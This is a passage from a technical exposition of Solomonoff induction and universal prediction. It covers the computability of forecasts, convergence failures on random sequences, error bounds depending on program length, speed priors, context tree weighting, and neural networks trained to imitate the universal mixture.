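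### Forecasts that move up and down

A forecast is a ratio of two probabilities, ξ_U(x1)/ξ_U(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. We can approximate both probabilities from below, but the ratio of these approximations can rise or fall. Suppose the current lower bounds are 0.20 for x1 and 0.40 for x, which gives a forecast of 0.50. If the bound for x rises to 0.50, the forecast falls to 0.40. If the bound for x1 then rises to 0.30, the forecast rises to 0.60.

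This might only mean that we have chosen a poor way to approximate the forecasts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that there is no better one: the forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg found a simpler proof, which adapts Putnam's construction. Suppose that a program could approximate the forecasts from below:

1. Consider longer and longer runs of ones, and look for a run after which the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2. There must be one, because the universal mixture learns the sequence of all ones. Lower bounds are enough to recognize it, since a lower bound above 1/2 can't later turn out to be wrong.
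2. Put a 0 after that run.
3. Add ones again until the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2, put in another 0, and continue in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so the universal mixture should learn to predict it. But wherever the sequence has a 0, the mixture gave a 1 a probability above 1/2. This contradiction shows that the program can't exist.

The forecasts are still limit-computable, since both parts of the ratio converge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because limit-computable quantities are exactly those with an anytime algorithm, which gives its current answer whenever we stop it.

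Sterkenburg doubts that this makes the ideal attainable. A forecaster must announce a number before the next symbol arrives, so it has to stop the approximation. If a program determines when to stop, the announced forecasts are computable, and Putnam's theorem applies to them. Otherwise, the method as a whole isn't computable either.

### Failure on some random sequences

The convergence theorem allows convergence to fail on a set of sequences with probability zero. One might expect these to be sequences that no one would call random. The usual definition of a random sequence is Martin-Löf's. A sequence of coin tosses is random in this sense if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as a check on the frequency of heads. Equivalently, the universal mixture never gives its first n symbols more than a fixed constant times their true probability, 2^(−n). A fair coin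 produces a random sequence with probability 1.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, showed that this expectation is wrong for some universal mixtures. Two earlier published proofs that the forecasts converge on all random sequences contained errors. The counterexample uses a fair coin:

1. Build a sequence α one symbol at a time. Choose 0 if a given universal mixture M gives the resulting string of length n a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. The probability M assigns to the first n symbols of α then never exceeds 2^(−n), so α is random.
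2. Think of sequences as ordered like binary fractions between 0 and 1. A program can approximate α with a series of sequences that only ever increase.
3. Let ν be the semimeasure that spreads probability evenly over all sequences smaller than α and gives none to larger ones. As the approximations to α increase, they allow more and more sequences, so ν is lower semicomputable.
4. Suppose the next symbol of α is 0. Every continuation with a 1 is then larger than α, so ν predicts 0 with certainty.
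5. Mix ν and M with weights of 8/9 and 1/9. The result dominates everything that M does, so it is also a universal mixture. But whenever the next two symbols of α are 0 and 1, it predicts the 0 with a probability of at least 2/3.

The true probability is 1/2, and α contains 0 followed by 1 infinitely often, in a fixed share of all positions, so the forecasts never converge. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the counterexample to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition. It also reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter later found failures for every predictor of Solomonoff's type.

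This doesn't contradict the central bound, because a fair coin produces exactly α with probability zero, so there is no practical risk. The result matters because the mixture over computable measures, which Levin's extension was meant to improve on, doesn't have this defect. Hutter and Muchnik prove that a version of this mixture, called D, converges to the true probabilities on every random sequence of every computable source.

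### Is the plain mixture approximable?

In 2001 Hutter called the mixture over computable measures approximable, which means limit-computable, but in 2007 he called it "completely incomputable" because no program can list the computable measures or decide whether a given function is a measure. Those reasons show that the mixture isn't computable, but not whether it is approximable. Hutter and Muchnik state in one place that D is not approximable, but elsewhere they only conjecture it.

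The 2001 statement is correct only with suitable weights. The proof uses Hutter's result in the 2005 paper that a function is approximable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any precision.

1. Go through all programs and read each one as a rule for giving next-symbol probabilities.
2. Follow a program as long as the oracle confirms that its next answer will arrive and the answer is acceptable.
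3. If the program fails at some point, keep the answers it has given and use 1/2 for every probability that is still undetermined.

A program that never fails adds the measure it computes to the list. A program that fails adds a measure given by a finite table of numbers followed by fair coin tosses, which is also computable. The list therefore contains all computable measures and nothing else, with many repeated. If the i-th item gets the weight 2^(−i), a program with the oracle can compute the mixture, so the mixture is approximable.

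The conjecture of Hutter and Muchnik is correct for the weights used in D. They start from Levin's list and keep only the true measures, giving the i-th item the weight 2^(−i)/i⁶ if it is a measure and 0 if it isn't. Each nonzero weight is larger than the sum of all later ones, so the total weight determines which items are measures, much as a binary number determines which powers of two it contains. If D were approximable, its total weight would be too, and a halting oracle could then decide which items are measures. But a halting oracle can't decide this, because it is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. D is therefore not approximable as a function on strings, but the argument doesn't settle whether its forecasts are, because they are ratios in which the total weight cancels out.

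The plain mixture is therefore not always "completely incomputable," because some versions of it are exactly as computable as the rescaled version of ξ_U.

### Why not keep the plain mixture?

Sterkenburg asks what Levin's extension gains if we have to give up computable forecasts anyway. The plain mixture over computable measures gives probabilities that sum to one. It also rests on the more natural assumption that the data come from a computable source. The corresponding assumption for ξ_U is that the data come from a monotone machine that is fed coin flips and may stop producing output.

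The plain mixture also keeps the guarantees that matter most for realizability. It satisfies the central bound for every computable source, and its regret relative to any computable predictor stays below a constant on every sequence. Hutter's result for coins with uncomputable biases still holds, because Laplace's mixture is a computable measure and so has positive weight in the plain mixture.

The universal mixture does have two advantages. First, its probabilities for whole strings have reliable lower bounds, which at any time give an upper limit on its total log loss so far. Second, its loss is bounded relative to more rivals. Hutter and Muchnik construct a sequence on which D gives the first n symbols at most about n · 2^(−√n) times the probability that the universal mixture gives them. After 10,000 symbols, D's total log loss is at least 60 nats higher, apart from a constant, and the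 gap grows without limit. But this sequence isn't random for any computable source, so the second advantage matters only to someone who already doubts that the source is computable.

Hutter preferred Levin's class for a different reason. In the 2005 paper, Hutter wrote that it matters for prediction that a mixture is computable in at least some weak sense, not whether it belongs to its own class. The approximable version of the plain mixture meets that condition, so Sterkenburg's question has no good answer by this criterion.

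Hutter and Muchnik define a compromise between ξ_U and D, a mixture W over functions that are either true measures or nearly so up to some length and zero on all longer strings. A program can list these functions because it extends each one only as far as it has confirmed that little probability is missing. As the data grow longer, the functions that become zero drop out and only true measures remain. W is lower semicomputable, like ξ_U, and converges on every random sequence, like D. It dominates every computable measure, which is all the central bound requires, but not all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

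## What a large class costs in error bounds

A mixture obeys the bound D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ) for every source μ in its class, so the size of the class affects the bound only through w_μ, the weight of the true source. If the class has |𝓜| members with equal weights, the bound is ln|𝓜|, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand members and 13.8 for a million. Doubling the class then adds only 0.69 nats, or one bit, to the bound on the loss over the whole future.

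The weights 2^(−K) also work for an infinite class. They give a bound of K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source μ, so the bound no longer depends on the number of sources in the class. For a source with a 20-bit program, the bound is 13.9 nats, about the same as for one of a million equally weighted candidates. It rises to 693 nats if the program is 1,000 bits long.

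### From log loss to errors

If the source is deterministic and the mixture predicts the symbol it considers most likely, its total number of errors is bounded. Whenever the mixture is wrong, it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that symbol is at least ln 2. Its total loss is at most ln(1/w_μ), so it makes at most log₂(1/w_μ) errors. With the universal weights this bound is K(μ), so the mixture makes at most 20 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit program, however long the sequence runs. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) bound the sum of the error probabilities on a computable sequence with a k-bit description by k ln 2 plus a term of order log k.

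On a random source, even someone who knows μ makes errors. Let E be the number they should expect over n symbols, and let S be the mixture's total expected squared error, which is at most ln(1/w_μ). Hutter proved in 2003 that the mixture's expected number of errors exceeds E by at most

S + √(4·E·S + S²)

As with the umbrella and the sunglasses, the excess becomes a vanishing share of the total if E grows without limit.

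### Errors that no predictor can avoid

A cleverer method than averaging can't remove this dependence on class size. Suppose a class contains 2ⁿ binary sequences, and each string of n bits begins exactly one of them. For any rule that predicts each next bit as 0 or 1, some sequence in the class has the opposite bit at each of the first n steps. The rule makes n errors on that sequence, and n equals log₂|𝓜|, the upper bound for equal weights.

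The same argument applies to the universal class. A sequence of n arbitrary bits followed by zeros has a program of about n bits, plus a few to state n. Any prediction rule makes n errors on at least one such sequence, and n/2 on average. For n = 1,000, it makes at least 450 errors on more than 99.9 percent of them. Errors proportional to K(μ) are therefore unavoidable for most sources of a given complexity.

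For random sources, Hutter replaces each fixed bit with a slightly biased coin. At each of n steps, every source in the class gives one of the two symbols probability (1 + ε)/2, and the 2ⁿ sources cover all the ways of choosing the likelier symbols. With equal weights, the mixture gives both symbols probability 1/2 at every step, regardless of the earlier symbols. Let n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Someone who knows the source expects to make 450 errors. Any predictor's expected errors average 500 over the class, so for some source it makes at least 50 more errors in expectation than someone who knows that source. The squared error S is 5, so the upper bound on the excess is 5 + √(4 × 450 × 5 + 25) = 100. This is twice the lower bound, and Hutter did not know whether the gap could be closed.

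In this example, S is far below ln|𝓜|, which is 693, so it doesn't show that the bound is tight when ln(1/w_μ) replaces S. For that, Hutter gives another example, a class of only two sources whose probabilities slowly approach 1/2. The excess there comes within a factor of about ln n of √(E · ln(1/w_μ)).

### What a place in the list costs

Levin's class comes as a numbered list, and we can describe any member by its number. Writing the number k in binary takes about log₂ k digits. The description must also mark its own end, which we can do by first stating how many digits will follow. This gives the upper bound that Hutter uses in the 2007 paper:

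K(k) ≤ log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k, up to a constant

The source in position one million therefore needs at most about 29 bits, or 20 nats of loss. The source in position one trillion needs at most about 51 bits, or 35 nats. Making the list a million times as long adds only 15 nats to the bound. The bound can still be large, because there are so many programs. A source whose shortest program has 1,000 bits may first appear around position 2^1000, whose logarithm is again 1,000 bits.

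Another way of assigning weights could favor particular sources, but no simple rule does much better overall. Suppose a program of length K(v) generates lower bounds for some other weights v. Those weights define a code in which the source μ has a codeword of about log₂(1/v_μ) bits. The program for the weights followed by this codeword is a description of μ, so

K(μ) ≤ log₂(1/v_μ) + K(v), up to a constant

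If the rule has a 50-bit program, it can improve the bound for any source by at most 50 bits, or 35 nats, apart from the constant. Hutter admits that this is "more of a bootstrap argument", since it covers only weights with short programs and so already assumes a preference for simplicity. Weights with a long program can give a much better bound for a particular complex source, if someone knows which source to favor.

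Favoring one source also means predicting worse on another. Hutter shows that accepting one extra unit of loss on a single source λ can reduce the loss on another source η by at most w_λ/w_η units. If λ has a 10-bit program and η has a 30-bit program, that limit is about a million units. In the other direction, one extra unit of loss on the 30-bit source reduces the loss on the 10-bit source by at most a millionth of a unit. Accepting slightly more loss on simple sources can therefore greatly reduce the loss on complex ones, and the universal weights don't determine whether that trade is worthwhile.

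The logarithm in the bound also depends on using the exact mixture. Suppose an approximation's total relative entropy from the mixture is η nats, averaged over data drawn from the mixture itself. A source with weight w contributes only a fraction w of that average, so the gap on data from this source may be as large as η/w. Li and Teng prove that gaps this large can occur for infinitely many computable sources, however small η is. Their construction changes the forecasts to 1/2 along a sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability. The changes barely affect the average, but if that sequence is the source, each one adds 1/2 to the squared error. The total squared error then grows exponentially with K(μ) instead of linearly. With η equal to one millionth and a 40-bit source, it can reach about a million, up to a constant factor, while for the exact mixture it stays below 28.

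### A game of dice

Hutter's 2003 paper expresses bits of complexity as rounds of a game. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. A deterministic rule decides which die the dealer throws, such as using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. In each round, a gambler pays $3 to bet on a color and gets back $5 if right.

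Someone who knows the rule wins two thirds of the bets and makes an average of 5 × 2/3 − 3 = 1/3 of a dollar per round. Someone who guesses at random loses 50 cents per round. A gambler who bets according to the universal mixture may lose money at first. Hutter's general bound on the number of rounds until the expected total profit is positive is

2 · 5 · (2 · 2 − 1/3) / (1/3)² · D_n = 330 · D_n

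The 5 is the difference between the best and worst result of a round, the 2 inside the parentheses is the highest profit, and 1/3 is the informed gambler's average profit. Since D_n is at most K(μ) ln 2, this comes to at most 330 ln 2, or about 229, rounds per bit of K(μ). A rule with a 20-bit program needs at most about 4,600 rounds.

Hutter attributes the large factor to noise. The gambler has to learn K(μ) bits from results that vary by $5, while the profit he is trying to detect is only a third of a dollar. Averaging out that much noise takes on the order of (5 ÷ 1/3)² = 225 repetitions per bit. Hutter offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

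The true number may be smaller, as Hutter points out. In this game we can show that it is, because the probabilities are never close to 1/2:

1. The true probability of black is always 1/3 or 2/3. The mixture bets on the wrong color only if its forecast is off by at least 1/6.
2. Each wrong bet therefore adds at least 2 × (1/6)² = 1/18 to the sum of squared errors. The expected sum is at most K(μ) ln 2, so the gambler should expect at most 18 K(μ) ln 2 wrong bets.
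3. A wrong bet lowers the chance of winning $5 from 2/3 to 1/3, which costs $5/3 on average. The total cost is at most 30 K(μ) ln 2 dollars.
4. At a third of a dollar per round, the informed gambler's profit covers this after 90 K(μ) ln 2 rounds, or about 62 per bit.

The 20-bit rule then takes at most about 1,250 rounds. If the rule about π needs a 300-bit program, the bound is 18,700 rounds.

### Comparison with a parametric family

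The excess loss of a mixture over a smooth parametric family grows like (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of parameters, while the universal mixture's excess loss on a computable source never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. In 2007 Hutter concluded from this and related bounds that the universal mixture is superior to all the usual priors for such families. This is correct in the limit, but the limit can be far away:

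| Observations | One parameter: (1/2) ln n | Ten parameters: 5 ln n | Universal bound, 20-bit source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 nats | 34.5 nats | 13.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 nats | 69.1 nats | 13.9 nats |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 138.2 nats | 13.9 nats |

If we ignore constants, the two expressions are equal when

n = 2^(2K(μ)/d)

With one parameter and a 20-bit description, the universal bound becomes better only after 2^40 (about 10^12) observations. With ten parameters and the same description length, it is better after 16. A fair eleven-sided die is such a source, since it has ten free parameters but a very short description.

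The first n observations determine about (1/2) log₂ n binary digits of each parameter. The universal bound becomes better than the family's bound once this number reaches about the number of digits that the source's program uses for each parameter. Until then, the family's bound is better because it counts only the digits that the data can determine, while the universal bound counts the length of the entire program.

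The constants matter more in the universal mixture's bound. For one parameter, each additional bit in K(μ) multiplies the crossing point by four, so ten more bits multiply it by about a million. But the table compares only bounds, and the universal mixture may do better than its bound for a single source, since its loss never exceeds that of Laplace's rule by more than a constant. Someone who knows that the data are coin tosses can avoid that constant by using Laplace's rule from the start.

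### The choice of universal machine

All these numbers depend on a universal machine that nobody has specified. The values of K on two machines can differ by at most the length of the program that translates between them, but that program may be long. We could build a universal machine that runs ordinary programs only after reading a million zeros. This would add a million bits to the complexity of almost every source, and about 693,000 nats to the bounds. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also points out that a sufficiently poor machine leads to arbitrarily large error bounds.

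As Sterkenburg explains, it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the difference between the complexities they assign to it, divided by its length, tends to zero. But if we fix the sequence first, the difference can be anything, depending on which machines we then pick. People who forecast from a given body of data are in the second situation.

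Predictions from short data can therefore be arbitrary, as Hutter concedes. For any short string and any next symbol, a universal machine could be designed so that the one-bit program 1 prints the string followed by that symbol, and every other program has to begin with twenty zeros. The one-bit program then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than one millionth. After the string, the mixture for this machine gives the chosen symbol a probability close to 1.

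Hutter usually ignores such constants, arguing that natural machines keep them reasonably small. In the 2006 paper, he counts 100 as a reasonable size, "maybe even 2^30", but not 2^500. A factor of 2^30 in a weight amounts to only 30 bits, but 2^30 bits in K would raise the dice game's bound, at 229 rounds per bit, to about 250 billion rounds. No one has yet defined "natural" for machines in a way that would settle whether these constants are small. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls this the most important open problem on his list for universal induction, and probably the hardest.

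### Background knowledge

Hutter responds to the problem of short data by arguing that real forecasters never start from nothing. They can write down everything they know as a string y and give it to the machine as an additional input. The complexity of a source μ is then K(μ|y), the length of the shortest program that computes μ given y. This is at most K(μ) plus a constant. If the shortest program for a source is 1,000 bits long, but only 50 bits long given a physics textbook, the bound falls from 693 nats to 35. Alternatively, the forecaster can place y in front of the data and predict the continuation of the combined string. With all of science in y, that string is much longer than a typical translation program, so the choice among reasonable machines matters less.

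This is a good reply for reasonable machines, but it doesn't define which machines are reasonable. However long y is, we can construct another universal machine that continues it in a strange way. The reply also helps only to the extent that the background covers the source. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* derives a relative bound of this kind, and the 2026 paper notes that the relevant complexity is small for many statistical models used in practice. But it concedes that the complexity of a real environment may be high whatever we already know, because parts of it are inaccessible until we observe them. It calls this a well-known weakness that has contributed to skepticism about Solomonoff induction.

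### Errors still to come

The data are also background knowledge. After any observed string, the central bound applies again with posterior weights in place of prior ones, so the expected future loss is at most the negative logarithm of μ's posterior weight. In the three-coin example, the 3/4 coin had a posterior weight of 27/46 after four tosses. If that coin is the source, the bound on expected future loss is 0.53 nats, compared with 1.10 at the start.

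Hutter's 2007 paper states a version for the universal mixture in terms of complexity. After n symbols, the expected future error is at most

[K(μ | x₁…xₙ) + K(n)] · ln 2

up to a constant. The example is a source that shows the same picture forever. Each symbol is a whole picture, and the picture has a complexity of a million bits. The original bound allows up to a million errors, which is useless, since anyone who has seen the picture a few times will expect it again. But given the first picture, the source has a very short program, which just repeats what it has seen. The bound on all later errors is therefore a small constant. The million bits were the cost of a single prediction, that of the first picture.

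Chernov and Hutter (2005), in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the example of a picture of about 6.3 million bits. They note that interesting pictures are simpler than random ones, but often only by a factor of 10 to 100, so the original bound would still be huge. Their result answers much of the complaint that K(μ) is too large to be useful, at least for sources whose complexity shows up early in the data. It doesn't help much when information about the source's program appears slowly, such as one new arbitrary bit a year.

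### No guarantee for the next symbol

A limit on the total loss also limits the average loss per step. If K(μ) ln 2 is 13.9 nats and the sequence has 10,000 symbols, the expected excess loss at a randomly chosen step is at most 0.0014 nats. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses a decomposition of this kind to conclude that Solomonoff induction succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it. But we can't infer from the average how good the next forecast will be, because the step at which we need it may not be typical.

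For independent tosses of a coin or die, there is a good bound for each step. The expected squared distance between forecast and truth at toss n is at most K(θ) ln 2 / n, up to a constant factor. For the universal class, Hutter found only a weak one. If the source is deterministic and its first n symbols have a program of length k, the probability that the mixture gives to a wrong symbol at step n lies, up to constant factors, between

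2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2k − K(n))

For a 20-bit program, the upper limit is below 1 only when K(n) exceeds 40. If we ignore constants, that can't happen before n reaches about a billion.

Because of the lower limit, the error probability on a given day depends on how simple the day's number is. If the sun has risen every day so far, the universal mixture gives a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to its not rising on day n. For most numbers near a million this is less than one in a million. For day 2^20, which has a short description, it is at least about one in 400, again ignoring constants. Hutter admits that this looks odd but considers it "not completely absurd", since software engineers did expect trouble on January 1, 2000. High values can't be too frequent, because the probabilities have a finite sum. And if we don't know when the sequence began, we have to average over the possible starting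 days, which smooths out the peaks. Still, the error probability tends to zero more slowly than any computable series with a finite sum. Hutter conjectured in 2009 that rescaling the mixture to remove its missing probability would not change this.

The total bound can also fail for a predictable part of an unpredictable sequence. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Hutter remarked in 2009 that any child would soon notice the repetition, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would detect it. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane later showed that the error probabilities on the repeated bits tend to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since shown that the sum of these probabilities can still be infinite.

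This is compatible with the regret bound. One computable predictor forecasts 1/2 for the free bits and copies the repeated ones, and the mixture's total loss exceeds this predictor's by at most a constant. If the mixture loses an infinite amount on the repeated bits, it must offset that loss by predicting the free bits better than chance. The bound K(μ) ln 2 on total error holds only if the whole source is computable, so the total error on a simple pattern in part of the data can exceed the pattern's own complexity.

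### When a smaller class is better

In the 2003 paper, Hutter also notes that someone with additional knowledge of the source might reduce the class and increase the weights. If the gambler in the dice game knows that the dealer uses one of a thousand rules, D_n is at most ln 1,000, and the argument above guarantees a positive expected profit after about 620 rounds. Without that knowledge, the guarantee may take 18,700 rounds for a rule with a 300-bit program.

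If the knowledge is wrong and the class is too small, the loss can keep growing with every step, whereas a class that is too large adds at most a fixed loss. On the coin with a bias of 0.9, the three-coin mixture loses about 0.072 nats per toss. After about 190 tosses, its total loss exceeds 13.9 nats, the most the universal mixture can lose on a 20-bit source.

The dice game also shows how long it can take for the larger class to earn more than a smaller one. Suppose the dealer follows the rule about π, and a gambler treats the throws as tosses of one biased coin. This gambler soon notices that black comes up about 63 percent of the time, bets on black in every round, and makes about 17 cents per round, half of what is possible. If the program for the rule is 300 bits long, the gambler who uses the universal mixture is guaranteed a higher expected total profit only after about 37,000 rounds.

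## What a large class costs in computation

For a source with a 100-bit program, the mixture's loss bound is about 69 nats. But a predictor that tries programs in order of length may have to run about 2^100 of them to reach that program, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion programs per second. Each additional bit of program length raises the loss bound by 0.69 nats but doubles the number of programs to try.

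### Limits on length and time

Some programs never stop, so a real predictor has to limit running time as well as length. The simplest method is to consider only programs of at most l bits and stop each one after t steps. One prediction then takes on the order of t·2^l steps. Hutter gives this figure for a bounded version of the agent AIXI, and he says this version is still superior to any other agent within the same limits. With l = 30 and t = 1,000,000, a computer that executes a billion steps per second needs about 12 days for one prediction. With l = 40, it needs about 35 years.

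A mixture over these programs still has bounded regret relative to each program within both limits. But it gives no weight to a 31-bit program, or to a 10-bit program that needs slightly more than t steps. Realizability therefore becomes a stronger assumption, because the source must have a program that meets length and time limits chosen in advance.

Levin search, published in 1973, removes the need to choose. In phase i, it runs every program p of length |p| ≤ i for 2^(i − |p|) steps. A program gets half as many steps for each additional bit of length, and twice as many in each new phase. A program p that needs t steps therefore finishes by about phase |p| + log₂ t.

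Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, calculate that the first k phases take 2^(k+1)·(k − 1) + 2 steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, after at most about 62 billion steps in total. Someone who knew the right limits in advance would still have the factor of 2^l and would need about 2 billion steps, so not knowing the limits multiplies the work by about 29.

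Hutter has also designed an algorithm without this factor. It searches through formal proofs to solve any well-defined problem almost as quickly as the fastest program for that problem, apart from an additive constant. Hutter concedes that this constant is even larger than 2^l and that the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

For some sources, there may be no feasible way to compute good forecasts. A stream cipher is a fast program that expands a short secret key into a long sequence of bits. If the cipher and key together take up 5,000 bits, the universal mixture makes at most about 5,000 errors on the sequence, however long it is. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance without the key. The source is in Hutter's class and the error bound holds, but calculating the mixture's forecasts would take an infeasible amount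 of computation.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building the cost of computation into the prior. In *The New AI*, he describes his speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. Filan and colleagues compare it with a variant of their own. For a string x, let t(p) be the number of steps that program p takes to print it. The variant is

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p)

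where the sum runs over all programs that print x. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, equals the same sum with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), up to a constant factor.

The loss bound follows from dominance, as before. If a program of length |p| prints the data in t steps, the total log loss under S_Kt is at most |p| ln 2 + ln t. For a 20-bit program that takes n² steps to print n symbols, this bound grows only logarithmically with n. It is about 41.5 nats after a million symbols, compared with a constant 13.9 nats without the penalty for time.

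Filan and colleagues prove a bound of this order for every source whose probabilities a program can calculate, at least up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. The class includes both random and deterministic sources. For decisions like the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses, the excess loss grows at most like √(n log n), so the average excess per decision still tends to zero.

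Filan and colleagues prove much less for S_Fast. A typical string of n fair coin tosses needs a program of about n bits, and S_Fast counts that length twice, so the method that works for S_Kt gives a bound that grows in proportion to n, which is useless. They suspect that S_Fast has no good guarantee for random sources but leave the question open.

| Predictor | Sources with a guarantee | Excess log loss after n symbols | Time needed in the worst case | Time needed on a polynomial-time sequence |
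|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture | All computable sources | Constant | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| S_Kt | Sources computable in polynomial time | Order log n | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| S_Fast | Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | Order log n | Exponential | Polynomial |

S_Kt, the prior with the better guarantee, takes longer to compute than S_Fast. To approximate either one, Filan and colleagues run the phases of Levin search and add up the contributions until the remainder is negligible. After k phases, the missing contributions total at most about 2^(−k) for S_Fast, but may total 2/(k + 1) for S_Kt, because it gives long programs more weight. If we ignore smaller factors, a string of 20 symbols requires about 40 phases for S_Fast and about a million for S_Kt, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before.

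The times in the table are upper bounds, but Filan and colleagues show that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior closely. They prove this with Putnam's construction under a time limit. If such a program existed, a predictor using it would be wrong at every step on some sequence computable in polynomial time, but the theorem allows only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

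In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor that runs in polynomial time. The user has to set limits on the source's running time and description length in advance, and the predictor's guarantee covers only sources within those limits.

Speed priors involve their own assumption about the world. Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber applies such a prior to the history of the universe and infers that the probability of this history continuing into the next phase of the search is at most 50 percent. This claim is much more specific than the claim that physics is computable, which shows how much a penalty for running time can add to Hutter's assumption.

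### A large class with structure

A mixture over a large class can take little computation if the members share most of their calculations. The best-known example is context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995. Its class consists of sources whose next symbol depends on at most the last D symbols. How many of those symbols matter may depend on what they are. For example, if the last toss was heads, the probability of heads might be 0.5 regardless of earlier tosses, but if it was tails, the probability might also depend on the toss before it. A tree of depth at most D describes which recent symbols matter, and each leaf has its own probability of heads.

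For depth 0 there is only one tree, a single coin. A tree of depth at most D is either a single coin or a split into two trees of depth at most D − 1, one for each possible last symbol, so the number of trees is the square of the number for depth D − 1, plus one. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) lists the counts for depths 0 to 5 as 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. For depth 20, the number of trees has about 185,000 digits.

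For depth 1, the two trees are a single coin and a pair of coins, one for tosses that follow heads and one for tosses that follow tails. Suppose the last toss was heads and the next eight alternate, starting with tails. We don't know the biases, so we use Laplace's rule for each coin, which adds 1 to each count. (The standard algorithm adds 1/2.) The single coin produces four heads and four tails. In the pair, the coin used after heads produces four tails, and the coin used after tails produces four heads.

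| Model | Probability of the eight tosses | Posterior weight | Forecast for tails next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | 1/630 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One coin after heads, another after tails | 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.0208 | – | 0.82 |

For depth 2 the same step applies twice. Let r be the probability of all the data under a single coin, a the probability of the tosses that follow heads under a coin of their own, and b the same for tosses that follow tails. Either of these groups can split again according to the toss before last, which gives the probabilities a₁a₂ and b₁b₂. The algorithm then calculates

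1. A = ½a + ½a₁a₂, for the tosses after heads
2. B = ½b + ½b₁b₂, for the tosses after tails
3. ½r + ½AB, for all the data

Multiplying out AB gives four products (ab, a·b₁b₂, a₁a₂·b and a₁a₂·b₁b₂), one for each way of splitting or not splitting the two groups. The single coin is the fifth and last tree. One multiplication therefore covers four trees, and the saving multiplies at each further level. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the final number is exactly the mixture's probability for the data.

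The weights also follow Solomonoff's pattern. A tree that a simple code describes in ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so the single coin gets 1/2 and each of the other four trees gets 1/8. Rathmanner and Hutter use this code length in place of Kolmogorov complexity and present the method as an approximation of the universal mixture.

A new symbol changes the counts only for the contexts that have just occurred, which are the last symbol, the last two symbols and so on up to the last D. Including the root, each symbol requires D + 1 updates, so a million symbols at depth 20 take about 21 million updates. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) describes storing the full tree as hopeless even for moderate depths, and recommends building only the branches that appear in the data.

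Using this class again requires a realizability assumption, namely that the source has limited memory. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) proves that the posterior probability of every wrong tree tends to zero, but only if the source is itself a tree model of bounded depth. A short program can compute the binary digits of π, but as far as anyone can tell, each digit is statistically independent of the digits just before it, so a context tree would predict them no better than chance. The limit on depth is less serious. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the trees can be arbitrarily deep, and Ryabko showed that a mixture over finite-memory sources can predict every stationary source well on average.

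### Neural networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to do most of the computation before the first prediction. Sampling from the universal mixture is much easier than calculating its probabilities, because it only requires running a program made of random bits. A flexible enough network can learn to imitate the mixture from such samples. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues tested how far this works in practice.

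They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They trained five types of neural network, each in three sizes, for 500,000 iterations of 128 sequences each. They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The context trees are the clearest test because context tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts for them. The largest transformers and LSTMs (two common types of network for sequences) matched it. For random programs, nobody can calculate the optimum, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with the loss implied by the length of a program that produces the sequence. All the networks did better, but the comparison is lenient because many programs can produce the same output and a mixture benefits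 from all of them.

The networks' training on random programs only partly carried over to other data. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs gained most on the context trees. The transformers failed even on context trees when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length. A true mixture's regret bound holds at every length, but a network that matches a mixture on short sequences may not match it on longer ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee universality.

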